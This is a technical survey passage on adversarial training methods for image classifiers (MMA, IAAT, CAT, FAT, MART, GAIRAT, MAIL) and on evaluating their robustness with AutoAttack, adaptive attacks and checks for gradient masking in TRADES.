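$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\big(0,\; d_{max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\big) + w \sum_{\text{wrong}} L_{CE}(x_j, y_j) \Big\}$$

The first sum covers the images that the model classifies correctly. It raises each image's margin up to a ceiling, $d_{max}$, beyond which the image adds nothing to the sum. Misclassified images have no margin to increase, so the second sum applies ordinary training to them, with weight $w$.

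The distance margin is hard to optimise because it is the length of the shortest successful perturbation, $\delta^*$, which has to be found by search and changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, which justifies standard adversarial training under ideal conditions, doesn't apply here because the set of allowed perturbations depends on the parameters.

Ding and colleagues prove that a simple procedure still works. Let $L(\delta, \theta)$ be the highest wrong score minus the true class's score at the perturbed image, so that it is negative when the prediction is correct and zero at the boundary. A gradient step that reduces $L$ at $\delta^*$, with a suitable step size, increases the distance margin. If the loss and the norm are smooth and $\delta^*$ is unique, then under a further technical condition

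$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta(x, y) = -c \, \nabla_\theta L(\delta^*, \theta), \qquad c > 0$$

The published formula omits the minus sign, although the algorithm moves in the right direction. The constant $c$ is large when the loss rises slowly as the perturbation grows. For ReLU networks, which are not smooth, the paper proves the weaker result that some change to the parameters lowers this loss and thereby increases the margin.

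The two-pixel cat from the introduction shows why. Its pixels are 120 and 165, its scores are 36 for cat and 33 for dog, and its distance margin is six levels. The shortest successful perturbation gives pixels of 114 and 171, where both scores are 34.2 and $L$ is zero. Suppose a training step raises the weight on the first pixel from 0.3 to 0.31. On the same perturbed image, cat now scores 35.3 and dog still scores 34.2, so $L$ falls to −1.14 and the attack fails. The distance margin grows to 8.2 levels.

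The proof concerns one image and assumes the attack has found the true $\delta^*$. In practice, each training step uses a whole batch, and moving the boundary away from an image of a cat can move it towards an image of a dog.

### What a fixed budget optimises

The same analysis explains what standard adversarial training does to the distance margin:

| Training budget | What a successful training step increases |
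|---|---|
| Equal to the distance margin | The margin itself |
| Smaller than the margin | A lower bound on the margin |
| Larger than the margin | An upper bound on the margin |

For the cat, $L$ starts at −3 and rises by 0.5 per level, so it crosses zero at six levels. With a budget of four levels, the worst loss is −1. If training lowers this worst loss, the attacker needs more than four levels to bring the loss back to −1, and even more to reach zero. The image therefore keeps a margin of more than four levels, although the boundary might still move a little closer.

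With a budget of eight levels, the worst loss is 1. Training might reduce it to 0.5 by flattening the loss curve in a way that moves its zero crossing from six levels to five. The attack at eight levels then succeeds with a lower loss, but a smaller perturbation is now enough to fool the model. The margin has shrunk even though an upper bound on it has increased.

The theorem uses the difference between scores as the loss, but it also holds approximately for cross-entropy when the budget is small enough. Ding and colleagues replace the highest wrong score with a smooth maximum over all the wrong classes. The resulting loss is always at least as large as the original and, for ten classes, exceeds it by at most 2.2. Its gradient points in the same direction as cross-entropy's.

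This is a good explanation for why standard adversarial training fails at large budgets. Early in training, almost every image is close to the boundary, so a large budget exceeds almost every margin. Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model at a fixed budget of 24/255 and got 10.9% natural accuracy. When they instead raised the budget linearly from zero over 50 epochs, natural accuracy reached 58.4% and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.1%.

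### The MMA algorithm and its results

For each batch, MMA training does the following:

1. **Split.** Separate the images that the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. **Attack.** Run PGD on each correct image, with the perturbation length stored from the image's last visit as the budget.
3. **Search.** Keep the direction of the perturbation and change only its length. If the attack succeeded, look for a shorter perturbation that just reaches the boundary, and if it failed, look for a longer one. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible lengths.
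4. **Store.** Save the new length for the next visit.
5. **Update.** Train on the clean version of every image, and on the perturbed version of each correct image whose margin is below $d_{max}$.

For a correctly classified image, the clean loss has a weight of 1/3 and the perturbed loss 2/3. Ding and colleagues added the clean loss because, without it, the loss changed so little around each image that PGD struggled to find good perturbations.

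They attacked each CIFAR-10 model with repeated PGD runs and with perturbations built on the other models, and counted an image as robust only if all 320 attacks failed:

| Model | Natural | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% |
| Standard, 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| MMA, $d_{max}$ = 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% |
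| MMA, $d_{max}$ = 20/255 | 86.6% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 29.8% | 16.6% |
| MMA, $d_{max}$ = 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% |

MMA is much less sensitive to its main setting than standard adversarial training is. Raising $d_{max}$ from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers natural accuracy by 4.2 points, while raising standard training's fixed budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16.3 points. This is useful when the developer doesn't know how strong the attacks will be.

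TRADES, however, was 5.7 points more robust than the best MMA model at 8/255 and had slightly higher natural accuracy. MMA was ahead only from 16/255 upwards, where both models fail on most images. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES model rather than training one in their own setup, so the gap doesn't come only from the training loss. They suggest that the two methods could be combined, since TRADES changes the loss and MMA changes the perturbation length.

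The clearest evidence that MMA works as designed is that it leaves fewer images with very small margins. Ding and colleagues trained models against $\ell_2$ attacks and measured the distance margins of 500 training images. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 with standard adversarial training, compared with 20.4% with MMA. They conclude that training with a fixed budget increases the margins of images that are already robust and "gives up" on many of the difficult ones.

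### Adjusting each image's budget

Balaji and colleagues' method, instance-adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), stores a budget $\epsilon_i$ for each image and revises it once per epoch, in steps of a fixed size $\gamma$:

- If the model still classifies the image correctly after an attack with a budget of $\epsilon_i + \gamma$, the budget rises by $\gamma$.
- If that attack succeeds but one with a budget of $\epsilon_i$ fails, the budget stays the same.
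- If both attacks succeed, the budget falls by $\gamma$.

The algorithm then averages the result with the previous budget so that the budget changes smoothly. If the model misclassifies an image without any attack, only the clean image is used in the loss. As written, the algorithm can run three attacks per image, two to choose the budget and one to train on, so it requires considerably more computation than TRADES.

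Training starts with about ten epochs with the same perturbation budget for every image. An untrained model misclassifies most images, so the rule would otherwise shrink nearly every budget at once. Without this warm-up, a ResNet-18 gained 2.4 points of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lost 3.1 points of robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, IAAT with the warm-up had 87.3% natural accuracy and 41.2% robust accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 42.4% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it gained 8.8 points of natural accuracy and lost 2.8 points of robust accuracy. Training with a smaller fixed budget can also raise natural accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained models at every budget from 1/255 to 8/255. IAAT had a better trade-off between natural and robust accuracy than the curve through those models, which is stronger evidence than a comparison with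 a single baseline.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, and tested it with attacks that succeed only if the model predicts a specific wrong label, chosen at random. These attacks are easier to resist than those that succeed with any wrong label.

| Training method | Natural | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
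| IAAT | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

IAAT did better than the standard model against attacks of up to 8/255 but much worse at 16/255, the budget used to train the standard model. IAAT trained on many images with smaller budgets than this, so it is a poor choice if the attacker is likely to use the full budget.

Balaji and colleagues found that many images with small budgets would also seem ambiguous to people. A perturbation of 16 levels made these images look like another class, while images with large budgets stayed recognisable. This suggests that the variation in distance margins comes partly from the images, not only from the model's mistakes.

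Customised adversarial training (CAT), by Cheng and colleagues, uses a rule that needs less computation than IAAT's. Each image's budget, $\epsilon_i$, starts at zero. Each time the image comes up in training, the program attacks it with a budget of $\epsilon_i + 0.005$, about 1.3 levels above the current one. If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger budget, up to a maximum of 8/255; otherwise its budget doesn't change. Unlike in IAAT, a budget never falls. The same attack supplies the training example, so the rule adds almost no computation.

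CAT also changes the label. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model should not be certain about an image that sits on the boundary, so they train it to match

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - 10\epsilon_i)\, y_i + 10\epsilon_i\, u$$

where $y_i$ gives the true class a probability of 1 and $u$ is a random set of class probabilities. An image with a budget of 8/255 keeps 69% of its original label, and an image with a budget of zero keeps all of it. (The paper's pseudocode has a different weight on $u$, with which the probabilities would generally not sum to one.)

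In a test of CAT with VGG-16, neither the adaptive budgets nor the softer labels alone improved robust accuracy much over standard adversarial training, but the two together did. This suggests that adaptive budgets may not help much by themselves in other methods either, because CAT without its label change is nearly the same as IAAT.

With a wide residual network, Cheng and colleagues report 93.5% natural accuracy and 73.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The same model's robust accuracy was 61.9% under the C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack, which lowers the score margin directly instead of raising the cross-entropy. A version of CAT that adds a similar term to its training loss reached 71.7% under C&W. These numbers need independent confirmation. The 11.5-point gap between two attacks at the same budget suggests that PGD missed many successful perturbations, and the best model of Bartoldson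 and colleagues, published four years later, reached only 74% under the stronger AutoAttack.

### Stopping the attack at the boundary

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, keep the perturbation budget unchanged but shorten the attack. (This Zhang is not the Zhang of the TRADES paper.) Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), checks the model's prediction at every PGD step. Once the model misclassifies the image, the attack takes $\tau$ more steps and stops. If the model never misclassifies it, the attack runs for all $K$ steps, as usual.

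Suppose an attack can take ten steps and a difficult image crosses the boundary at the third. With $\tau = 1$, training uses the image after four steps. Standard adversarial training uses it after ten, when it may be deep among images of another class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this "cross-over mixture". In the seventh layer of a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, they found that full PGD mixed the classes heavily, while PGD that stopped at the boundary left them largely separate.

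In effect, FAT trains each image at roughly its distance margin or at the full budget, whichever is smaller. MMA does something similar but also searches beyond the budget. FAT needs no stored budgets or search, and it saves computation because many attacks end early. The saving shrinks as the model becomes more robust and attacks take longer to succeed.

The method has a theoretical justification similar to that of TRADES. An example counts toward the robust error if the ball around it contains any misclassified point, regardless of how badly the model misclassifies that point. If the surrogate loss is at least 1 at every misclassified point, the lowest loss among those points is enough to bound the error from above, and using the most damaging point makes the bound higher than necessary.

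Values of $\tau$ from 0 to 3 are enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ grew, while robust accuracy rose until $\tau$ reached about 2 and then levelled off. With a ResNet-18, FAT also worked at perturbation budgets above about 0.06, or 15 pixel levels, where standard adversarial training broke down.

Stopping the attack early during training does seem to reduce robustness to more thorough attacks somewhat. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) compares the best checkpoints of both methods on a wide residual network. Under 20-step PGD, FAT had a robust accuracy of 51.2% and standard adversarial training 52.0%. When the attack had five random starts of 40 steps each, FAT fell to 46.1% and standard adversarial training only to 51.3%. The final checkpoints, however, were within 0.3 points of each other under either attack.

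### Misclassified images and MART

MMA, IAAT and FAT with $\tau = 0$ all leave an image unperturbed if the model already misclassifies it. An experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020) suggests that this is a mistake. According to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), they took a model with 87% accuracy on its training images and selected the 13% it misclassified, along with an equally large sample of correctly classified ones. They then repeated adversarial training, each time leaving one of the two groups unperturbed. Robustness dropped drastically when that group was the misclassified images and only slightly when it was the correctly classified ones.

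Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), therefore perturbs every image and concentrates the robustness penalty on those that the model finds difficult. With $x'$ as the attacked image, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \beta\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\Vert\, p(x')\big)$$

The loss differs from that of TRADES in three respects:

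- TRADES applies cross-entropy to the clean image, and MART applies it to the attacked one. The true label therefore corrects the prediction on the attacked image directly in MART. The TRADES penalty only brings the predictions on the two images closer together, even if both are wrong.
- The second term is new. It grows when the model gives any single wrong class a high probability.
- TRADES gives the KL divergence the same weight for every image, whereas MART multiplies it by $1 - p_y(x)$, the probability that the model gives to wrong classes on the clean image.

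*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets $\beta$ to 6 for MART, following the original paper.

Later papers disagree about how to treat misclassified images. *A3T* (2022) attributes each misclassification to nearby training images of another class, and perturbs the misclassified image to lower its loss, whereas an attack raises it. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues for dividing images more finely, with correctly classified images split into two groups by whether the attack succeeds, and misclassified images into three by what the model predicts after the attack.

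### Weighting images by how easily they can be attacked

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* introduces GAIRAT, a method that applies the full attack to every image but weights the images unequally in the loss. The paper motivates this weighting with networks' limited capacity. Even large networks that fit all their clean training images fail to fit all the attacked ones within 100 epochs. As training goes on, the attack fails on more and more of the images, and these dominate each update even though the model has little left to learn from them. The paper attributes robust overfitting to this imbalance.

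GAIRAT measures an image's closeness to the boundary by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model, out of a maximum of $K$. The weight is

$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(s + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

where the developer chooses the shift $s$. The program then divides the weights by their sum over the batch. As in IAAT, there is a warm-up, during which all images count equally.

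Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, criticise the step count as a measure of robustness. It can take only 11 values in a ten-step attack, and it depends on the path the attack takes. In one example, ordinary PGD stalled after 14 steps and had not fooled the model after 50, so the image looked very robust. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the model after about 15 steps.

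Their alternative, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), uses the model's probabilities. The probability margin of an image is

$$PM = p_y - \max_{k \ne y} p_k$$

The margin, PM, ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero on the decision boundary. It can be computed for either the clean or the attacked image. Each example's weight is $1/(1 + e^{\gamma(PM - b)})$, where $b$ is the margin at which the weight is one half and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows. The weights are then scaled to average one.

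The probability margin has the same weakness as the score margin, since a model can increase it without moving its boundary at all.

### The weights for an easy and a difficult image

The table compares the methods on two images. There are three classes, and the first is the correct one for both images. The difficult image is the one from the earlier TRADES calculation. The settings are $\beta = 6$ for TRADES and MART, $K = 10$ and $s = -1$ for GAIRAT, and $\gamma = 5$ and $b = 0$ for MAIL. The MAIL values are only illustrative.

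| | Easy image | Difficult image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, clean | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Probabilities, attacked | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Attack steps needed | More than 10 ($\kappa$ = 10) | 3 |
| Probability margin, attacked | 0.73 | −0.1 |
| TRADES: weight on the KL divergence | 6 | 6 |
| MART: weight on the KL divergence | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| GAIRAT: weight on the attacked loss | 0.000006 | 0.88 |
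| MAIL: weight on the attacked loss | 0.025 | 0.62 |

MART weights the difficult image six times as heavily as the easy one, and MAIL weights it about 25 times as heavily. GAIRAT weights it more than 100,000 times as heavily, which effectively removes the easy image from training. An image on which the attack fools the model after five steps would have a GAIRAT weight of 0.12, so GAIRAT concentrates on images for which the attack succeeds within the first few steps.

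Cross-entropy already favours difficult images without any of these weights. The loss under attack is 0.16 for the easy image and 0.92 for the difficult one, so the difficult image accounts for 85% of the total in standard adversarial training and more than 99% with the MAIL weights. The argument for GAIRAT is that this emphasis from cross-entropy is too weak in adversarial training, because the model learns to prevent large losses and the remaining losses differ too little to separate important images from unimportant ones.

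These methods also differ in which part of the TRADES loss they weight. The GAIRAT version of TRADES multiplies the cross-entropy on the clean image by $\omega$ but leaves the KL divergence unweighted. It therefore puts more emphasis on labelling vulnerable images correctly, but doesn't strengthen the robustness penalty on them.

On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.0% to 57.8% and lowered natural accuracy from 86.9% to 85.8%. Combined with FAT, it reached 56.2% robust and 88.6% natural accuracy, better than standard adversarial training on both. But in the same paper, ResNet-18 models trained with GAIRAT and with standard adversarial training both had around 40% accuracy under the C&W attack. Wang and colleagues found that GAIRAT did much worse than standard adversarial training under that attack. They report that MAIL performs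 better than earlier methods against a variety of attacks, whether added to standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART.

### Results against TRADES

Few of these papers train TRADES themselves. The comparisons below are for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a test budget of about 8/255, with TRADES at $\beta = 6$ wherever the source gives a value:

| Method | Natural | TRADES: natural | Robust | TRADES: robust | Attack |
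|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, $d_{max}$ = 32/255 | 84.4% | 84.9% | 47.2% | 52.9% | Combined PGD attacks |
| TRADES with FAT, 8/255 | 86.6% | 84.9% | 56.0% | 56.6% | PGD, 20 steps |
| TRADES with FAT, 16/255 | 84.4% | 84.9% | 57.1% | 56.6% | PGD, 20 steps |
| MART | 84.2% | 84.2% | 58.6% | 56.4% | PGD, 20 steps |

The MMA row comes from Ding and colleagues, who ran the same attacks on both models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the TRADES figures from the original paper and copied its evaluation. Cheng and colleagues collected the MART row from separate papers, so small differences in that row may come from the details of the attack. Cheng and colleagues also list MART at 54.6% and TRADES at 52.0% under the C&W attack. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues list TRADES at 54.5% under that attack, which would make the two methods nearly equal.

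At a budget of 8/255, adding FAT to TRADES gained 1.7 points of natural accuracy and lost 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 3 makes a similar trade, gaining 3.0 points of natural accuracy and losing 1.2 points of robust accuracy in Lee and colleagues' ResNet-18 results. The result at $\beta = 1$ is more encouraging because FAT raised both natural accuracy, from 88.6% to 89.9%, and robust accuracy, from 49.1% to 49.7%.

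FAT may help TRADES most at large budgets. A ResNet-18 that Addepalli and colleagues trained with ordinary TRADES at 16/255 had a robust accuracy of only 35.6% at 8/255, while the wide network trained with FAT at the same budget reached 57.1%. The networks and attacks differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. A developer who needs a budget well above 8/255 has a good reason to try FAT's early stopping, which takes only a few lines of code and makes training faster. At the usual budget, none of these comparisons shows a large and reliable gain over a well-tuned TRADES model.

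## Testing whether the measured robustness is real

Attacks differ so much in strength that the same model can have a robust accuracy of 81% or 53%, depending on the test. The TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues released in 2019 is a good example. It is a WRN-34-10 with $\beta = 6$, and its natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 84.92%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later tested the same model with stronger attacks. Every figure in the table is for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031:

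| Attack | Robust accuracy | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 81.58% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepFool, $\ell_2$ version | 81.55% | Zhang and colleagues |
| C&W | 81.24% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepFool, $\ell_\infty$ version | 61.38% | Zhang and colleagues |
| FGSM | 61.06% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | Zhang and colleagues |
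| PGD, five runs of 100 steps | 55.24% | Croce and Hein |
| The same, with the C&W loss | 54.06% | Croce and Hein |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | Croce and Hein |

Each figure is an upper limit on the model's real robust accuracy, so the lowest, 53.08%, is the closest estimate.

The result that made TRADES known largely holds under AutoAttack, the stronger test. A network from Mądry and colleagues with standard adversarial training has 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so TRADES's lead over it shrinks only from 9.6 points to about 9.

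### Why the figures differ

The three figures above 81% are probably that high because the attacks and the budget use different norms. L-BFGS, the $\ell_2$ version of DeepFool and the usual form of C&W all search for a perturbation with a small $\ell_2$ length. Such a perturbation can change a few colour values by far more than the eight levels the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows. The tester then counts the image as robust, even if some perturbation within the budget would fool the model. Switching DeepFool to the $\ell_\infty$ norm lowers its figure by 20 points, which supports this explanation.

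The C&W loss, which targets the score margin, is not weak in itself. When Croce and Hein maximised it with PGD inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, accuracy fell to 54%. Readers can therefore learn little from "C&W" in a table of results unless the paper also gives the norm, the number of steps and how the attack enforces the budget.

Increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps took 50 times the computation but lowered the measured robustness by only 0.18 points. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so they consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Restarting the attack from new points and changing its loss each had a larger effect.

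The loss matters because cross-entropy pursues every wrong class at once. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla_x \big(f^i_\theta(x) - f^y_\theta(x)\big)$$

so each wrong class pulls the image in its own direction, in proportion to its probability. To fool the model, it is enough for one wrong class to overtake the true one. The C&W loss uses only the strongest wrong class at each step, which helps most when several wrong classes have similar probabilities.

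### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The tester has nothing to tune, which removes a common source of weak evaluations.

The first attack, APGD-CE, is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16 levels for a budget of 8, to explore the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This catches models that look robust only because the tester chose a poor step size.

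The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$DLR(x, y) = -\frac{f^y_\theta(x) - \max_{i \ne y} f^i_\theta(x)}{f^{\pi_1}_\theta(x) - f^{\pi_3}_\theta(x)}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. For the image with scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the DLR loss is −0.5. If the model multiplies all its scores by 1,000, the DLR loss is still −0.5, but the probabilities of dog and ship become so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds them to zero. The cross-entropy then has a gradient of zero, so PGD can't move the image. AutoAttack runs a targeted version of the DLR attack, which tries to make the model predict each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

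The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, much as MMA training does, and then checks whether that perturbation fits the budget. It uses gradients of the scores rather than of a loss, so it can work where the loss has no useful gradient. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, keeps the changes that help the attack, and stops after at most 5,000 queries to the model.

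Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models show why the combination is useful. One model, by Atzmon and colleagues, has scores so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Another, by Xiao and colleagues, has scores that jump as the image changes.

| Model | Natural | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
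| MMA | 84.4% | 50.1% | 41.7% | 42.5% | 55.5% | 41.4% | 47.2% |
| Very large scores | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Discontinuous scores | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

For TRADES, the other three attacks together fool only two of the 10,000 test images that the targeted DLR attack doesn't. More surprisingly, AutoAttack lowered MMA's robust accuracy by almost six points, even though Ding and colleagues had counted an image as robust only after 320 attacks failed. Those attacks were all PGD runs or perturbations built on other models, so the number of attacks mattered less than their variety.

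On the discontinuous model, FAB failed completely, and only Square Attack came close to the combined result. Even AutoAttack was too weak for this model. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8%.

For 48 of 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein sensibly recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. A good AutoAttack score does not guarantee that a model is robust, especially if its architecture is unusual.

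### Adaptive auto attack

Lee and colleagues measured the class differences in this report with adaptive auto attack (A3), from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022). A3 chooses starting directions that suit the particular model, whereas ordinary PGD starts in a random direction. It also uses statistics gathered during the attack to discard images that seem too hard to attack, which leaves more steps for the others.

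The paper tested both changes on four defended models, using a basic attack of repeated FGSM steps. On three of them, the better starting directions lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and discarding images lowered it by another 0.1 to 0.2. On the fourth, which used the feature scattering defence, the starting directions alone lowered it from 55.0% to 38.2%, and discarding images lowered it further to 36.7%. A3 therefore mainly lowers the measured robustness of models on which an attack gets stuck near a bad starting point.

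A3 reached a lower robust accuracy than existing attacks in every case, with about a tenth of the iterations. This makes it practical for experiments with dozens of models. But it depends on gradients, so a gradient-free test is still worthwhile.

### Gradient masking in TRADES

Most of the broken defences in these tests used unusual losses or architectures. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that ordinary TRADES can also produce gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with $\beta = 3$, batches of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had very different results:

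| Run | Natural | PGD, 10 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6% | 24.4% | 23.9% | 21.3% | 21.7% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 18.9% | 19.2% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer comparing these models with ten-step PGD would choose the masked one because it has better natural accuracy and a better PGD score, but it is only half as robust. The three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack each give a robust accuracy of about 19%, only slightly below the normal run, and most of the problem shows up under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

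Li and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each of several settings. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of masked runs out of ten on CIFAR-100, with a learning rate of 0.1:

| $\beta$ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
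| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta = 3$ with batches of 128, all ten runs were masked at a learning rate of 0.05, but none were at 0.01. At $\beta = 1$, every run was masked at every learning rate tested. Cutting the learning rate during training, as most developers do, did not prevent masking at $\beta = 1$ either. Three such runs averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

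The number of classes seems to matter as well. With batches of 256, only one of 18 CIFAR-10 runs was masked, at $\beta = 1$. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, five of the six runs at $\beta = 1$ or 3 were masked, but none of the three runs at $\beta = 6$ were.

These results are reassuring about the usual CIFAR-10 settings. The 2019 model had a higher accuracy under Square Attack than under PGD, as it should if its measured robustness is real. At $\beta = 1$, Lee and colleagues' A3 result was only about a point below the PGD result that Zhang and colleagues reported for their own model. But on a dataset with 100 or more classes, a developer who tries several values of $\beta$ should run Square Attack at every one, because models trained with low values may otherwise seem much more robust than they are.

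### The signs and the probable mechanism

Masking can start without any obvious change in PGD accuracy. Li and colleagues detect it with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further the attack could still raise the loss if the loss were linear around the attacked image $x^k$:

$$FOSC(x^k) = \epsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x L(x^k) \rVert_1 - \big\langle x^k - x,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle$$

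If the gradient for one colour value is 0.5 per level and the budget is eight levels, a value that the attack has raised by all eight levels contributes 4 − 4 = 0 to the FOSC. A value raised by only two levels contributes 4 − 1 = 3, because the attack has used only part of the budget. In the masked runs, the FOSC rose sharply, and the gradients at different steps of the same attack pointed in increasingly different directions. A plot of the loss around an image also looked jagged.

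The FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would not detect the problem in a model like the one with very large scores. It therefore can't replace Square Attack.

Masking can also show up as a sudden narrowing of the gap between clean and attacked accuracy on the training images, which takes no extra computation to check. In the masked run that Li and colleagues studied most closely, this happened around epoch 102, and in some later epochs the model classified attacked images better than clean ones. Teymourian and colleagues describe a similar symptom in training with single FGSM steps, where some attacked images have a lower loss than the originals, even though the attack is meant to raise the loss.

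Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the TRADES penalty. Training can reduce this penalty by making the loss surface so rough that the attack no longer finds large differences between the clean and attacked predictions. Around epoch 102, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady, which fits this explanation. But this evidence comes from one run, and the explanation doesn't account for why a smaller weight on the penalty makes masking more common.

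They also compare TRADES with adversarial logit pairing, an earlier defence that researchers abandoned after finding gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this comparison in 2019, pointing out that TRADES finds its adversarial examples by maximising the penalty and that its loss has theoretical support. Neither point rules out masking, because the theorem behind the loss assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, and here the attack fails to find it.

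### The proposed remedy

Some masked runs recovered without help. In one, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142, the FOSC dropped to almost zero, and training then continued normally. Li and colleagues concluded that a large parameter update had moved the model out of the rough region, and they designed a remedy that deliberately triggers such updates.

After each epoch, the program calculates the FOSC on the validation images. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the program adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten of the next epoch's 195 batches. The program never saves a model whose FOSC is above the threshold.

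| CIFAR-100 runs, $\beta = 3$ | Natural | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.4% | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Masked | 54.2% | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Same seeds as masked, with the remedy | 52.9% | 24.5% | 20.0% |

The remedy restores normal robustness and has little downside. Adversarial weight perturbation did not prevent the masking. Setting $\beta = 6$ is a simpler option. On CIFAR-100 with a falling learning rate, it gave 24.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.9% at $\beta = 3$, and none of the three runs showed masking. The remedy is most useful to a developer who needs a low $\beta$ for natural accuracy.

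### GAIRAT under a stronger attack

GAIRAT, the reweighting method from the previous section, is a second case of overestimated robustness. It outperformed standard adversarial training when attacked with PGD, but not when attacked with C&W.

Gradient masking is only one possible reason why PGD finds fewer adversarial perturbations than C&W on a model trained with GAIRAT. GAIRAT gives very little weight to images that take many steps to fool, so training does little to keep the true class well ahead of the others on them. If several wrong classes then have similar probabilities, PGD on the cross-entropy pushes toward all of them at once, while C&W concentrates on the strongest. PGD would therefore miss some perturbations that C&W finds, even if every gradient were accurate.

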